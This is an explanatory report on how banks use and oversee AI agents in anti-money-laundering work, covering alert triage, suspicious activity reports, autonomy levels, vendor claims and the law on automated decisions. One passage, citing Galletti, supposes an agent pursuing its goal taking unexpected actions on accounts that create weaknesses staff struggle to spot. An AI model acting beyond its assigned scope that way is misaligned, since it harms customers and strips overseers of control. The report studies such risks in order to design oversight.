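# AI agents in bank compliance and anti-money-laundering work, and how they are overseen

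## How a bank handles a money-laundering alert, and what an AI agent does

Anti-money-laundering (AML) work is how banks detect and report the movement of criminal money. Officials at the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimate that laundering amounts to 2.1 to 4% of the world economy, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of the technical literature. Banks monitor their customers' transactions, investigate what the monitoring flags, and send the authorities a confidential report on anything that still looks suspicious. Staff have traditionally investigated by hand, opening one record after another. Banks and their suppliers now give parts of this work to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that choose their own steps, use tools and databases, and may act on the results.

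### What the law asks of a bank

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard, which requires banks to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones (Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues, *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, 2023). National law specifies the thresholds and deadlines. In the United States, the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Two federal bodies explain what the law requires in practice: the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, and the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which publishes the manual that bank examiners use.

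Before any money moves, know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who a customer is, who owns it if it is a company, and what the account is for. The bank must update this information as risks change. The ownership rules may soon change. On 19 November 2026, FinCEN published a proposal on verifying the owners of business customers, with comments open until 19 January 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026).

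Once the account is open, the bank must file a routine currency transaction report when cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing about them looks odd. The suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report, requires judgement. Under the rules in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must file one when transactions total $5,000 or more and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they may involve laundering, that someone designed them to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, or that they have no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. The bank does not have to prove the underlying crime, which is a job for the police. American financial institutions filed 4.7 million SARs and 20.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking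 Journal.

A bank and its staff may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it. Many countries call this offence tipping off. The bank also may not reveal whether a SAR exists, and must refuse to produce one if a private litigant subpoenas it. Any information that would reveal a report is confidential too, so an agent's working notes and chat logs need the same protection as the SAR itself. In return, federal law shields the bank from civil liability for reporting.

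### The path of an alert

A case usually starts when monitoring software raises an alert because a transaction matches a rule or its statistical score passes a threshold. Some cases start when a teller notices something suspicious or the police send a request.

The alert then goes to triage, a first review that either closes it or sends it on for investigation. A survey of mostly European institutions by the consultancy EY (2018) found that 89% had a generalist "level 1" team to gather information and filter out obvious false positives, and the same share passed suspicious cases to a specialist "level 2" team. The specialist reads the KYC file, the account history and outside sources such as news coverage, then writes up the findings and recommends whether to file a SAR.

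An authorized individual or committee makes the final decision on whether to file a suspicious activity report. FFIEC's manual calls this decision "inherently subjective" and directs examiners to judge the bank's process more than its individual choices. The manual also advises banks to record their reasons for not filing. More recent guidance from the regulators, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), states that banks don't have to keep such a record and that a short statement is usually enough if they do.

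If the bank decides to file a suspicious activity report, it has 30 calendar days, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. That period starts when a review gives the bank reason to suspect that the activity meets the legal definition, not when the software raises the alert, although FFIEC expects the review to finish within a reasonable time. To file, someone completes the form and writes its narrative, the one place where the bank explains what happened and why it looks suspicious.

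The bank decides separately whether to restrict or close the account. Filing a report does not by itself oblige it to drop the customer, and police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so that they can watch it. FFIEC advises banks to ask for such requests in writing and to set their own criteria for closing accounts after repeated reports.

Most of the work comes early in this process. In EY's survey, 67% of investigators did first reviews, 22% did detailed investigations, 7% handled regulatory filings and 4% checked quality. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied the 2018 costs of 11 American banks and found that monitoring and investigating took about 83% of what they spent on suspicious activity reporting, while completing and filing the reports took about 7%. An agent that only drafts these reports therefore does work that accounts for a small part of the spending.

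Two other kinds of work run alongside alert handling and feed into it. In KYC work, front-line staff collect a new customer's details, a second person (often the compliance officer) checks them, and the bank assigns a risk rating that determines how closely it will monitor the account. Later KYC reviews repeat these steps, and investigators compare alerts with the expected activity on file. Sanctions screening checks whether a customer or payee is a person on the government's list. True matches are extremely rare. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study of 19 large American banks by their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute, found a median true-match rate of 0.00004%.

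### Why most alerts come to nothing

A false positive is an alert that turns out to involve nothing reportable. Most occur because honest customers far outnumber money launderers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a bank's million customers launder money, and that a rule flags half of them but only 1% of everyone else. The bank gets 500 useful alerts and 9,990 useless ones, so about 95% of its alerts are false positives.

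Ordinary events can also look odd in account records. FFIEC gives the examples of an inheritance, a gift and the sale of a house, each of which puts an unusual sum into an account. Monitoring systems often cover only part of a customer's activity, and 53% of EY's respondents generated alerts for single accounts. In corporate banking, EY attributed 15% of alerts to data errors.

Articles on the subject commonly put the false-positive rate at 90 to 95% or higher, but that range has no known primary source. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) gives "more than 90 percent" in a footnote without a source. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) cites a 2020 paper by Han and others for a rate above 90%, and *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites a 2021 work by Lannoo and Parlour for a rate of 95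 to 98%. The review *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* cites another publication for a rate of over 98%. None of the four gives the alert counts behind its figure.

In actual counts, the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR) varies widely. One community bank in GAO's study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs, or roughly 0.1% of alerts. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs. That suggests a rough rate of 4%, though several alerts can lead to one SAR and some SARs begin without an alert. EY found that 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a SAR, compared with 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in markets businesses. The commonly quoted range is therefore plausible for a large bank but can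 be badly wrong for a particular one, so a bank that wants to know what an agent has improved needs its own baseline.

After a bank files a SAR, it typically "hears nothing more", according to the American Bankers Association, which lobbies for more feedback. In practice, then, a "false positive" is an alert that the bank's staff decided not to report, and even a careful count can't show whether the customers were guilty. New software is usually judged against these past decisions, including the mistaken ones.

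### Four kinds of system

Vendors apply the word "AI" to very different products, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by what they put out.

Fixed rules generate alerts. The FFIEC describes typical filters, such as cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000, or deposits of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. It is easy to see why such a rule fired, but a launderer who knows the threshold can stay below it, so banks keep their thresholds confidential. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) tested whether customers of the Danish bank Spar Nord were splitting payments to stay under its hidden limits. It found no sign of this, and the pattern of transactions did not shift when the bank moved a threshold. The $10,000 limit for cash reports cannot be kept secret because the law that sets it is public.

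*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* describes a bank that ran transactions through 70 to 100 rules, then used a statistical model to score some of the simpler alerts from 1 to 100 for unusualness. The bank tried two uses of the score. In one, planners used it to put the riskiest alerts first. In the other, the system closed the lowest-scoring alerts before any investigator saw them, and a dedicated team evaluated the closures. This kind of automatic closure does not require a language model.

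*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a production system in which a statistical model scores customers for risk and a language model summarises the reasons for an analyst. In one case, the statistical model placed a customer at the 99.44th percentile of risk. The language model's summary cited money from 97 different counterparties in 180 days, transfers to nine countries and a fairly low total value. The analyst confirmed it as a money-mule case, in which someone passes criminal money through their own account. The language model explained the score but did not help produce it or look for further evidence.

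An agent searches for information itself, starting from a goal, such as resolving an alert, and choosing each query based on what the last one returned. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that plan a case, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and check the draft SAR, which a human investigator then revises. A 2025 discussion paper from EY's Canadian firm divides the work similarly. The tool assembles the file, answers questions about transactions and writes up the case, while the investigator decides whether to file a report. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes more autonomous agents, which take an investigation from alert to case closure while people only handle exceptions, supervise and coach. EY and McKinsey both sell this kind of work, so their papers are better evidence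 of what banks are considering than of what the agents achieve.

A single alert may pass through several of these systems. A rule may trigger it, a model may score it, and an agent may summarize it. Calling the whole arrangement "an agent" makes it harder to tell which part made a given mistake.

### An invented case: the importer

The following case is invented. A small company that imports kitchenware and sells it to shops has held its account for four years. Its KYC file lists expected cash deposits of up to $15,000 a month and one foreign supplier. Over three weeks, the owner makes 11 cash deposits at three branches, each between $8,600 and $9,900, totaling $102,300. Three wires then send $98,000 abroad to a trading company that the file does not mention. The deposits trigger the bank's rule for cash amounts just under $10,000.

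Splitting up cash transactions is a crime, called structuring, if the customer does it to avoid the $10,000 report, so the amounts alone are not proof. FinCEN's 2025 guidance states that transactions at or near the threshold are not, on their own, enough to require a SAR. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the report. An agent that only confirms the pattern adds nothing to the alert, so it has to search for evidence of the customer's purpose.

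Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, set out the evidence that such a review draws on: the alert itself, transactions, customer details, bank policy and past cases. Applied to the importer, a sensible order would be this:

| Order | Record | What it helps to settle | What the agent finds (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert record | Which rule fired, and on what | 11 deposits under $10,000 |
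| 2 | KYC file and risk rating | What the bank expected | Up to $15,000 cash a month; one named supplier |
| 3 | Twelve months of transactions | When the behaviour changed | Cash near $12,000 a month until three weeks ago |
| 4 | Earlier alerts and reports | Whether the customer avoids cash reports | One deposit of $12,400 eight months ago, which the bank duly reported |
| 5 | Wire records | Who receives the money | A trading company, new to this account |
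| 6 | Company registers and news | Whether the recipient is a real business | Registration five months old; no news coverage |
| 7 | Bank policy and similar cases | How the bank treats this pattern | Unexplained cases go to level 2 |

The agent starts with the bank's internal records because they are quick to check and may fully explain the alert. If the KYC file had described a cash-heavy market trader, the agent might have needed little else. It goes on to search company registers because the wire records show an unfamiliar recipient. The bank will have some record of that recipient because American banks must keep identifying information on transfers of $3,000 or more. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had proposed lowering this threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers, but withdrew the plan in November 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer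 Proposal* (2026).

Torres and colleagues would let the agent retrieve only the evidence it needs and would attach an access label to every item, which matters most for earlier suspicious activity reports (SARs).

The agent's output should include enough information for an investigator to challenge its recommendation. Torres and colleagues propose a format that contains a recommendation to dismiss, monitor or escalate, a measure of confidence, a rationale with a citation for each main claim, and suggested next actions. It also separates evidence for the conclusion from evidence against it and from missing information. For the importer, the agent recommends escalation because of the sudden rise in cash, the use of three branches and the young trading company. The reported deposit of $12,400 counts against escalation, because a customer trying to avoid cash reports would be unlikely to make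 it. The source of the cash and what the wires paid for are still unknown. The agent suggests that the investigator ask for sales records and the supplier's invoices without hinting that the bank might file a report.

Two quite different explanations fit this file. The owner may have begun selling at weekend markets, taken out an insurance policy that covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises, and found a cheaper supplier. Or she may be depositing a drug dealer's takings, and the trading company may ship nothing. Real investigations depend on the same sort of detail. PwC's *Towards Better Transaction Monitoring?* (2019) describes an Australian case in which a syndicate sent transfers abroad in amounts below AUD 10,000. The telling facts were that the sender was also the recipient overseas, and that the addresses and dates of birth varied from one transfer agent to the next. A key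 member was sentenced to seven years and four months in prison.

### Two ways to be wrong

If the bank closes the alert on the dealer and the money did come from crime, the first people harmed are the victims of that crime, who will never know that the bank had a chance to report it. The bank may face no consequences. Under the FFIEC's manual, examiners should not criticise a bank that followed a sound process and decided against filing a report, unless the failure is significant or shows bad faith.

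That tolerance does not extend to repeated failures. Commonwealth Bank of Australia agreed in 2018 to pay US$534 million over more than 50,000 breaches connected with its cash deposit machines, according to Global Financial Integrity, a research group. Ireland's central bank fined Coinbase Europe, a cryptocurrency exchange, €21.5 million after coding errors let large volumes of transactions bypass its automated checks, according to IBTimes UK's *The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Drive*. An agent is more like that software than like a careless analyst, because if it misreads one importer, it is likely to misread every similar one until somebody notices.

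Suppose the owner really does sell at markets, but the bank reports her. She will not learn of the SAR, cannot correct it and has no civil claim against the bank for filing it. Her details enter a database that authorised users searched 63.9 million times in a year, a figure that the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, quotes in an attack on the system. She may also lose her account. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018) reports that an estimated 80% of banks in communities on the US border with Mexico had closed customer accounts in response to laundering risk. In a survey for GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), 40 of the 86 responding banks that served money transmitters had dropped at least one for reasons related to money laundering. Some of those customers had failed to supply information, and others had become unprofitable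 because of the cost of checking them.

Needless reports also burden police, though how much is disputed. At the banks that kept track in the Bank Policy Institute's study, a median of 4% of SARs drew a follow-up inquiry. That figure understates how often SARs are used, since investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. In GAO's survey of six federal agencies, 72% of staff who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in that work.

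A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report suspicious activity and has legal protection when it does report. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) attributes over-reporting to this imbalance, which leaves the police searching for a few useful reports among many. Agents could worsen the problem by making reports easier to write. A specialist whom Thomson Reuters interviewed expects agents to increase the number of SARs but not necessarily their quality.

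## Choosing which compliance work to give an agent

A bank has to choose a task for an agent and decide how much of that task the agent may complete without a person. The agent might only search the news for a customer's name, or it might close thousands of alerts that no employee opens.

### Comparing the tasks

A task suits an agent when errors do little harm, the bank can undo them, and staff can check the output quickly. High volume makes a task more worth automating, but it also multiplies any mistake the agent makes consistently. The ratings below are judgements for a typical retail bank.

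| Task | Harm of an error | Can the bank undo it? | Volume | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Moderate: the investigator works from an incomplete file | Yes, until the case closes | High | Easy for what is in the file, hard for what is missing |
| Adverse-media search (news linking a customer to crime) | Moderate: a namesake's story, or a missed one | Usually | High | Easy to open a cited article, hard to confirm that there was nothing to find |
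| KYC refresh | Moderate and delayed: a wrong risk rating weakens later monitoring | Mostly, at the next review | Steady | Fairly easy, field by field against documents |
| Sanctions-match review | Severe if the agent dismisses a true match | Rarely, once the payment has left | Very high | Easy when a birth date or country differs, hard when records are sparse |
| Triage | Severe for a wrong closure, slight for a wrong escalation | Rarely, because nobody looks again | Very high | Hard: the right answer often stays unknown |
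| Investigation | Severe in both directions | Partly: a bank can reopen a case but cannot make the police forget a report | Low | Hard: the outcome rests on judgement |
| Tuning monitoring rules | Severe and widespread: one bad threshold hides many transactions | The setting, yes; the missed months, only by rerunning old data | A few changes a year | Moderate: staff can replay past transactions |

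An agent that gathers evidence may leave something important out, even though this work looks like the safest choice because an investigator still makes the decision. Staff can quickly compare a balance or a date with the account record, but they will struggle to notice an omission. In the importer's case, an agent that missed the reported deposit of $12,400 would deliver an accurate file that lacked the best evidence in the owner's favour.

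An agent's work is easiest to check where an independent record of the right answer exists. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gives the example of a language model extracting a settlement amount, which an ordinary program can compare with the ledger. Much KYC work is similar, since a bank can check a date of birth against a passport and a director's name against a company register. Triage and investigation are harder to hand over because no such record exists for questions like whether $102,300 in cash makes sense for a kitchenware importer.

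Sanctions-match review is easy to check in some ways and hard in others. Many false matches can be ruled out by a simple fact, such as birth dates 30 years apart, which a reviewer can confirm in seconds. But true matches are so rare that a program that dismissed every match would almost always be right, so high overall accuracy is no reason to trust an agent with this work.

Tuning the monitoring rules takes little staff time and carries a risk that is easy to overlook. An investigator may catch an agent's mistake in a case file, but nobody reviews an alert that a new threshold prevented. An agent can still be useful if it proposes a change, shows which past alerts that change would have prevented, and leaves the decision to a person.

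Practitioners mostly recommend the same order. In *AI, BSA/AML, & First Line Transactions*, Brewer tells community banks to start with assistive functions and put their governance in writing before they expand. KPMG's *Mind the gaps* draws on interviews with 20 leaders of compliance operations at US banks in the first half of 2026. Many of these banks were comfortable buying outside products for tasks that involve little sensitive data, but felt they had to keep the logic of high-risk decisions in-house.

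### A ladder of autonomy for one alert

The importer's alert can also pass through the same agent in very different ways. The ladder below runs from least to most autonomy.

1. The agent gathers. It assembles the KYC file, a year of transactions and the trading company's registration, and an investigator studies them and decides. The bank saves search time. It loses the chance discoveries that investigators make while going through the records themselves.

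2. The agent recommends. It adds a proposal to escalate, with reasons. The bank gains speed and more uniform treatment of similar alerts. It loses some independent judgement, because the investigator sees an answer before forming one, and people tend to accept a machine's answer without enough checking (automation bias).

3. The agent closes with approval. Suppose it finds proof that the owner trades at weekend markets. It prepares the closure, which takes effect when a person approves it. The bank saves most of the remaining time on routine alerts, but approval can become a formality. A reviewer who approves 400 closures in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

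4. The agent closes alone, and staff check a sample. Human work no longer grows in step with the number of alerts, which is the main attraction. The bank gives up the second look at every alert outside the sample. If 10 of 10,000 closed alerts should have led to a report, a random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them.

5. The agent acts on the account. It holds the next wire or freezes the balance, which can stop criminal money before it leaves. If the owner is honest, she cannot pay her supplier, and the harm comes before anyone has looked at her case. If she is guilty, a sudden freeze may alert her to the bank's suspicion, or spoil an arrangement in which the police had asked the bank to keep the account open.

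It makes sense for a bank to let an agent escalate alerts on its own well before letting it close them on its own. If the agent wrongly escalates the importer's alert, a specialist spends some time reading the file and corrects the mistake, but if it wrongly closes the alert, probably nobody reads the file. A bank can also vary the agent's autonomy by type of alert, for example by letting it close sanctions matches where the birth dates differ but only make recommendations on unexplained cash.

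Letting an agent act on an account carries a further risk, because its actions change the systems it keeps working in. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent pursuing its assigned goal may take an unexpected action that creates a weakness staff struggle to spot in real time. The problems can then compound as the agent continues. For instance, freezing an account causes payments to fail, which may set off more alerts for the same agent to handle.

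### What banks have announced

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) says that agents have halved the time its staff need to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, 24 June 2026). The bank, which has assets of $34.6 billion, uses two agents from Nasdaq Verafin, a supplier of financial-crime software. One reviews sanctions alerts, and the other supports enhanced due diligence (EDD), the closer checks that banks make on higher-risk customers.

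In Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, David Dawson, FNBO's Bank Secrecy Act officer, says investigators used to collect information by hand from several systems, so they started their cases from different points. Nasdaq Verafin reports a 50% saving in time spent on EDD and sanctions alerts, a narrower set of work than the one Crosman reported. It describes the EDD agent's output as recommendations for human review, which places that agent on the second rung of the ladder.

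Nasdaq Verafin also sells a more autonomous option, which its *Agentic AI Workforce* calls auto-dispositioning. Agents decide whether to clear an alert or escalate it to a person. The company's agent for money-laundering alerts currently automates only cash structuring alerts, the kind the importer triggered. These are a hard kind to start with because they depend on what the customer intended. Nasdaq Verafin says over 650 institutions are "already seeing results" but does not name one that lets the agents close alerts on their own.

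On 4 May, FIS, which supplies core banking software to thousands of institutions, announced a Financial Crimes AI Agent built with the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models (FIS, 2026). When a case opens, the agent collects evidence from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known laundering patterns and brings the highest-risk cases to an investigator, who makes every decision. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were among the first banks to work with the agent during its development. By 16 October, FIS was offering it to all US banks, including non-clients, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026).

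An agent that ranks cases influences the outcome even if it decides none of them. Investigators have limited time and a legal deadline, so they may look only briefly at cases at the bottom of the list. A bank that uses such an agent only to assist investigators should therefore check the low-ranked cases too.

Goldman Sachs began with accounting for trades and onboarding clients. Marco Argenti, its chief information officer, told American Banker that fixed rules already handle most of this work but leave thousands of exceptions, such as an identity document that is about to expire. Agents built on Claude review the documents and make what he calls "micro decisions", such as whether a client's spouse also owns part of a company and so needs a separate KYC check. People oversee the work. Anthropic engineers had spent six months inside the bank when Goldman disclosed the project, which was still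 "in the early stages", according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*.

HSBC (2026) has so far published only a plan. On 17 June 2026, it announced a partnership with Google Cloud that it expects to produce more than 200 new uses of AI in two years, including agents that detect financial crime earlier. The bank monitors nearly a billion transactions a month and expects to intervene "twice as fast" when it detects a risk. It has not specified which steps the agents will take, though it promises to keep human judgement at the core. When it announced a separate agreement with the French company Mistral, HSBC listed anti-money-laundering checks as a future area of focus.

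### How common agents are

Survey evidence suggests that most banks have gone less far than these announcements imply. Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025) draws on an online survey of 125 institutions, of which 44% were traditional banks, 28% credit unions or similar mutuals, and 28% digital banks. The study carries the branding of Hawk, which sells AI software for this market. About two-thirds of respondents worked in risk or technology jobs, so most were describing investigators' work from outside.

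Almost half of the respondents (48%) said their institution was testing or piloting AI, 16% said it had AI in operation, and 6% said it used AI at scale. One in ten used AI at scale against fraud, compared with 5% in AML transaction monitoring. Another 26% either did not use AI for transaction monitoring or left its use to individual employees. All these figures cover every kind of AI, including older statistical models.

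Agents were much rarer. Chartis Research found that 21% of institutions used them for case management and investigations, 14% for sanctions screening, 11% for AML transaction monitoring and 4% for regulatory reporting. Over the next two to three years, 84% planned to spend more on agents, though most of them expected an increase of 25% or less. Respondents expected agents to change case investigations most, followed by SAR drafting.

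AI-Radar's *HSBC and Google Cloud* reports a higher figure from a 2026 study by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 52% of respondents were adopting agents. That study covers the whole financial sector, so it gives little idea of how many banks use agents on money-laundering alerts.

### What the productivity figures measure

McKinsey puts the productivity gain at 15 to 20% when AI assists investigators, and at 200 to 2,000% when agents complete whole cases and each person supervises 20 or more agents. It attributes both ranges to its own experience, but does not identify the banks or cases or explain how it measured the gains.

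The direction of that contrast is plausible, because if a person must still work through every case, their time limits the saving. The top of the range is harder to accept. A gain of 2,000% means that each employee handles 21 times as many cases, spending less than 5% of the former time on each. Yet McKinsey also expects people to handle the most complex exceptions, which it puts at less than 15 to 20% of the total. At that rate, if an exception took only as long as an average case used to, each employee could handle at most five to seven times as many cases, a gain of roughly 400 to 570%. Complex cases usually take longer, which would lower the gain further.

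FNBO's figure is hard to interpret for a different reason: the gain depends on whether the bank halved the research time or the time for the whole job. Suppose an alert takes an hour, with 40 minutes for research and 20 for making and recording a decision. Halving the research time saves 20 minutes, or a third of the total. Halving the whole hour would let investigators handle twice as many alerts, a gain five times as large as the best McKinsey reports for assistance.

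| Claim | Who reported it | Comparison given | Evidence on missed crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNBO: 50% less time on EDD and sanctions alerts | The supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, with the bank's cooperation | No starting time or number of alerts | A statement about quality assurance, without counts |
| FIS: investigations cut from hours to minutes, or from days to minutes | The supplier, FIS, before general release | None; both versions appear in the same announcement | None |
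| Goldman: the same staff handle five to ten times the cases | Its chief information officer, in American Banker | None | None |
| Sanctions agents eliminate 80 to 90% of false positives | KPMG, from its interviews | No alert counts | None |
| Agents raise productivity by 200 to 2,000% | McKinsey, from its own projects | No starting level | None |

FNBO also uses a separate tool for fraud cases. It saves 11 to 13 minutes per case and makes investigations 35 to 40% faster, according to Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO's Fraud Case Investigation*. Together, these figures imply that a case used to take about half an hour, which gives a bank a better baseline to compare with its own records. Pindrop sells the tool, and the saving may not carry over to laundering cases, which differ from fraud cases.

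A Texas community bank provides a weaker baseline. An analyst there told Thomson Reuters that enhanced due diligence took "a day or two" when the analyst was new to the job and now takes half a day with the company's software. Some of that improvement might have come with practice, even without the software.

Speed figures also don't measure missed crime, the error that matters most to crime victims. An agent can shorten a review by searching fewer records. FIS listed cost per case, low-value manual work and review time as the measures for evaluating its agent, but not missed crime. KPMG's false-positive figure has a related problem, because the bank has to know which alerts were truly false before it can count how many the agent removed correctly.

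On the Nasdaq Verafin product page, Dawson says that in FNBO's quality assurance the agents identify "100% of cases requiring further review". This is the closest thing to a measure of missed cases, but he gives no number of cases and does not explain who decided which needed review. An agent that escalated every alert would also score 100%, so judging the agents requires knowing the share of harmless alerts they escalated too.

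Chartis Research asked institutions which benefits they had expected from AI and which they had obtained. Catching more threats was among the top five expected benefits for 82% and among the top five realised ones for 70%. For lower costs, the figures were 26% and 77%. These are respondents' impressions and cover all types of AI, but they suggest that banks have found it easier to cut costs than to improve detection.

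### The case for more autonomy, and the reasons to wait

Supporters of fuller automation can point to the present system's poor results. McKinsey cites an Interpol estimate that the financial industry detects only about 2% of criminal money flows, even though spending rose by up to 10% a year in some advanced markets between 2015 and 2022. Human reviewers have weaknesses too. Argenti argues that criminals usually defeat a company by tricking its people, and that an employee's instincts can fail after lunch or near the end of a shift. In *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, Patil, Bid and Basu (2026) expect coordinating agents to replace onboarding checks that separate teams now carry out one after another.

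Interpol's estimate does not by itself justify automatic closure, because an agent that closes alerts cannot find crime that never triggered one. A stronger argument for automatic closure is that if an agent could review an extra alert for a few cents, a bank could lower its alert thresholds and examine activity it now ignores. An agent that only assists investigators cannot make this possible on the same scale, because every extra alert still takes up an investigator's time.

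That argument depends on what banks do with the savings. Nasdaq Verafin says FNBO can redirect up to 50% more investigator capacity to deeper analysis, and a compliance chief interviewed by Chartis wants to move people to more valuable work. But 52% of Chartis's respondents expected agents to reduce the number of compliance staff, most of them by a moderate amount. If a bank cuts jobs and keeps its thresholds the same, automation will make its AML work cheaper but no better at finding crime.

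Compliance teams that adopt agents slowly worry largely about whether they could defend the agent's work afterwards. In Chartis's survey, 60% of respondents ranked failure to meet regulatory and audit requirements as the top risk of agents. A vice-president at a large bank told KPMG that a computer "cannot be the last actor on an audit log" for a decision on a SAR. That is one banker's reading of the rules, though KPMG treats it as the regulators' position. Supervisors also dislike surprises. *Banks urged to keep regulators in the loop on AI plans* quotes James Candelmo, the head of AML at PNC Bank, among others, and includes risk managers' arguments that compliance teams should own the technology they use.

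Testing is another obstacle. Banks usually run a new system alongside the old one until its results are predictable, but an agent may handle the same alert differently on different days. KPMG attributes this to models that learn continuously, though a language model's parameters normally stay fixed between releases. Its answers can still change after a supplier's update or a change to the agent's instructions, and some models vary from one run to the next. A bank therefore cannot assume that test results for one version hold for the next.

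KPMG's interviewees keep customers' personal information behind their own firewalls, and sharing it with a new supplier requires long internal reviews, which cause further delay. Many banks also store their records in old systems that weren't designed for this use, so they add agents to single steps and leave the rest of the process unchanged. KPMG sells managed services as the remedy for these problems, so it has an interest in making them sound serious. However, Chartis's respondents reported similar problems, most often naming a lack of in-house expertise as their main business obstacle and poor data as their main technical one.

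As they used AI more, a third of Chartis's respondents grew more concerned about the difficulty of interpreting or trusting its output, while 13% grew less concerned. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust a machine's output. Investigators have traditionally learned this by working on simple alerts, which banks want to automate first. The risk that Chartis's respondents most often ranked second was a combination of job losses, fading expertise and over-reliance on automation.

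The disagreement is about whether an agent would miss more crime than the people it replaces, and the figures from FNBO, FIS, Goldman and HSBC do not show this. A bank can still get much of the time saving by having an agent gather evidence on every alert and escalate the worrying ones. Sanctions matches that a plain fact rules out are good first candidates for an agent to close without approval, once the bank has measured how often it gets them wrong. Alerts like the importer's should come last, because the answer depends on why the customer behaved as she did.

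## What an agent may lawfully decide without a person

The main anti-money-laundering laws of the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom and the United States do not expressly require a person to look at every alert. The law places tighter limits on an agent when its decision changes how the bank treats the customer. These limits are strictest in the EU, where new rules apply from 10 July 2027. The EU column below shows the law from that date.

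| Decision | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | No express need for a person, but the bank must record its assessment | No express need for a person, but staff must pass on any suspicion | No express need for a person, but the compliance programme must be sound |
| File a SAR, or decide not to | The compliance officer is responsible and sends the report | The nominated officer decides | The bank decides; one regulator has accepted automatic filing in simple structuring cases |
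| Change a risk rating | A person must intervene if the change alters the checks on the customer | Safeguards apply if the effect on an individual is significant | No specific rule |
| Refuse or end an account | A person must intervene, and the customer can seek an explanation and challenge the decision | An automated decision about an individual is usually lawful with safeguards | No general rule |

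### General rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Article 22 protects individuals, so a corporate account holder cannot rely on it directly.

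The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, considered whether a business can avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. A lender had refused a consumer a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only passed on information and its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw "strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would have owed her none and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

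It is uncertain how far this ruling applies within a single bank. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. Evidence that a bank's staff almost always follow their agent could lead to a similar finding. But the court stressed that the case involved three parties, and a bank that runs its own agent is better placed to explain the result. Hamburg's data protection commissioner read the ruling broadly on the day it was issued, saying that AI systems that prepare decisions are comparable to credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*.

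The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, deals with banks specifically. Article 76(5) lets them make decisions through automated processes, including AI systems, on these conditions:

- The system uses only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's customer due diligence rules.
- There is "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction (one outside a continuing customer relationship), or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The intervention must ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate.
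- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a SAR.

This right to an explanation appears wider than the GDPR's. It belongs to the "customer", which can be a company. It also covers decisions "resulting from automated processes", so it seems to apply even if an employee signs off on the result.

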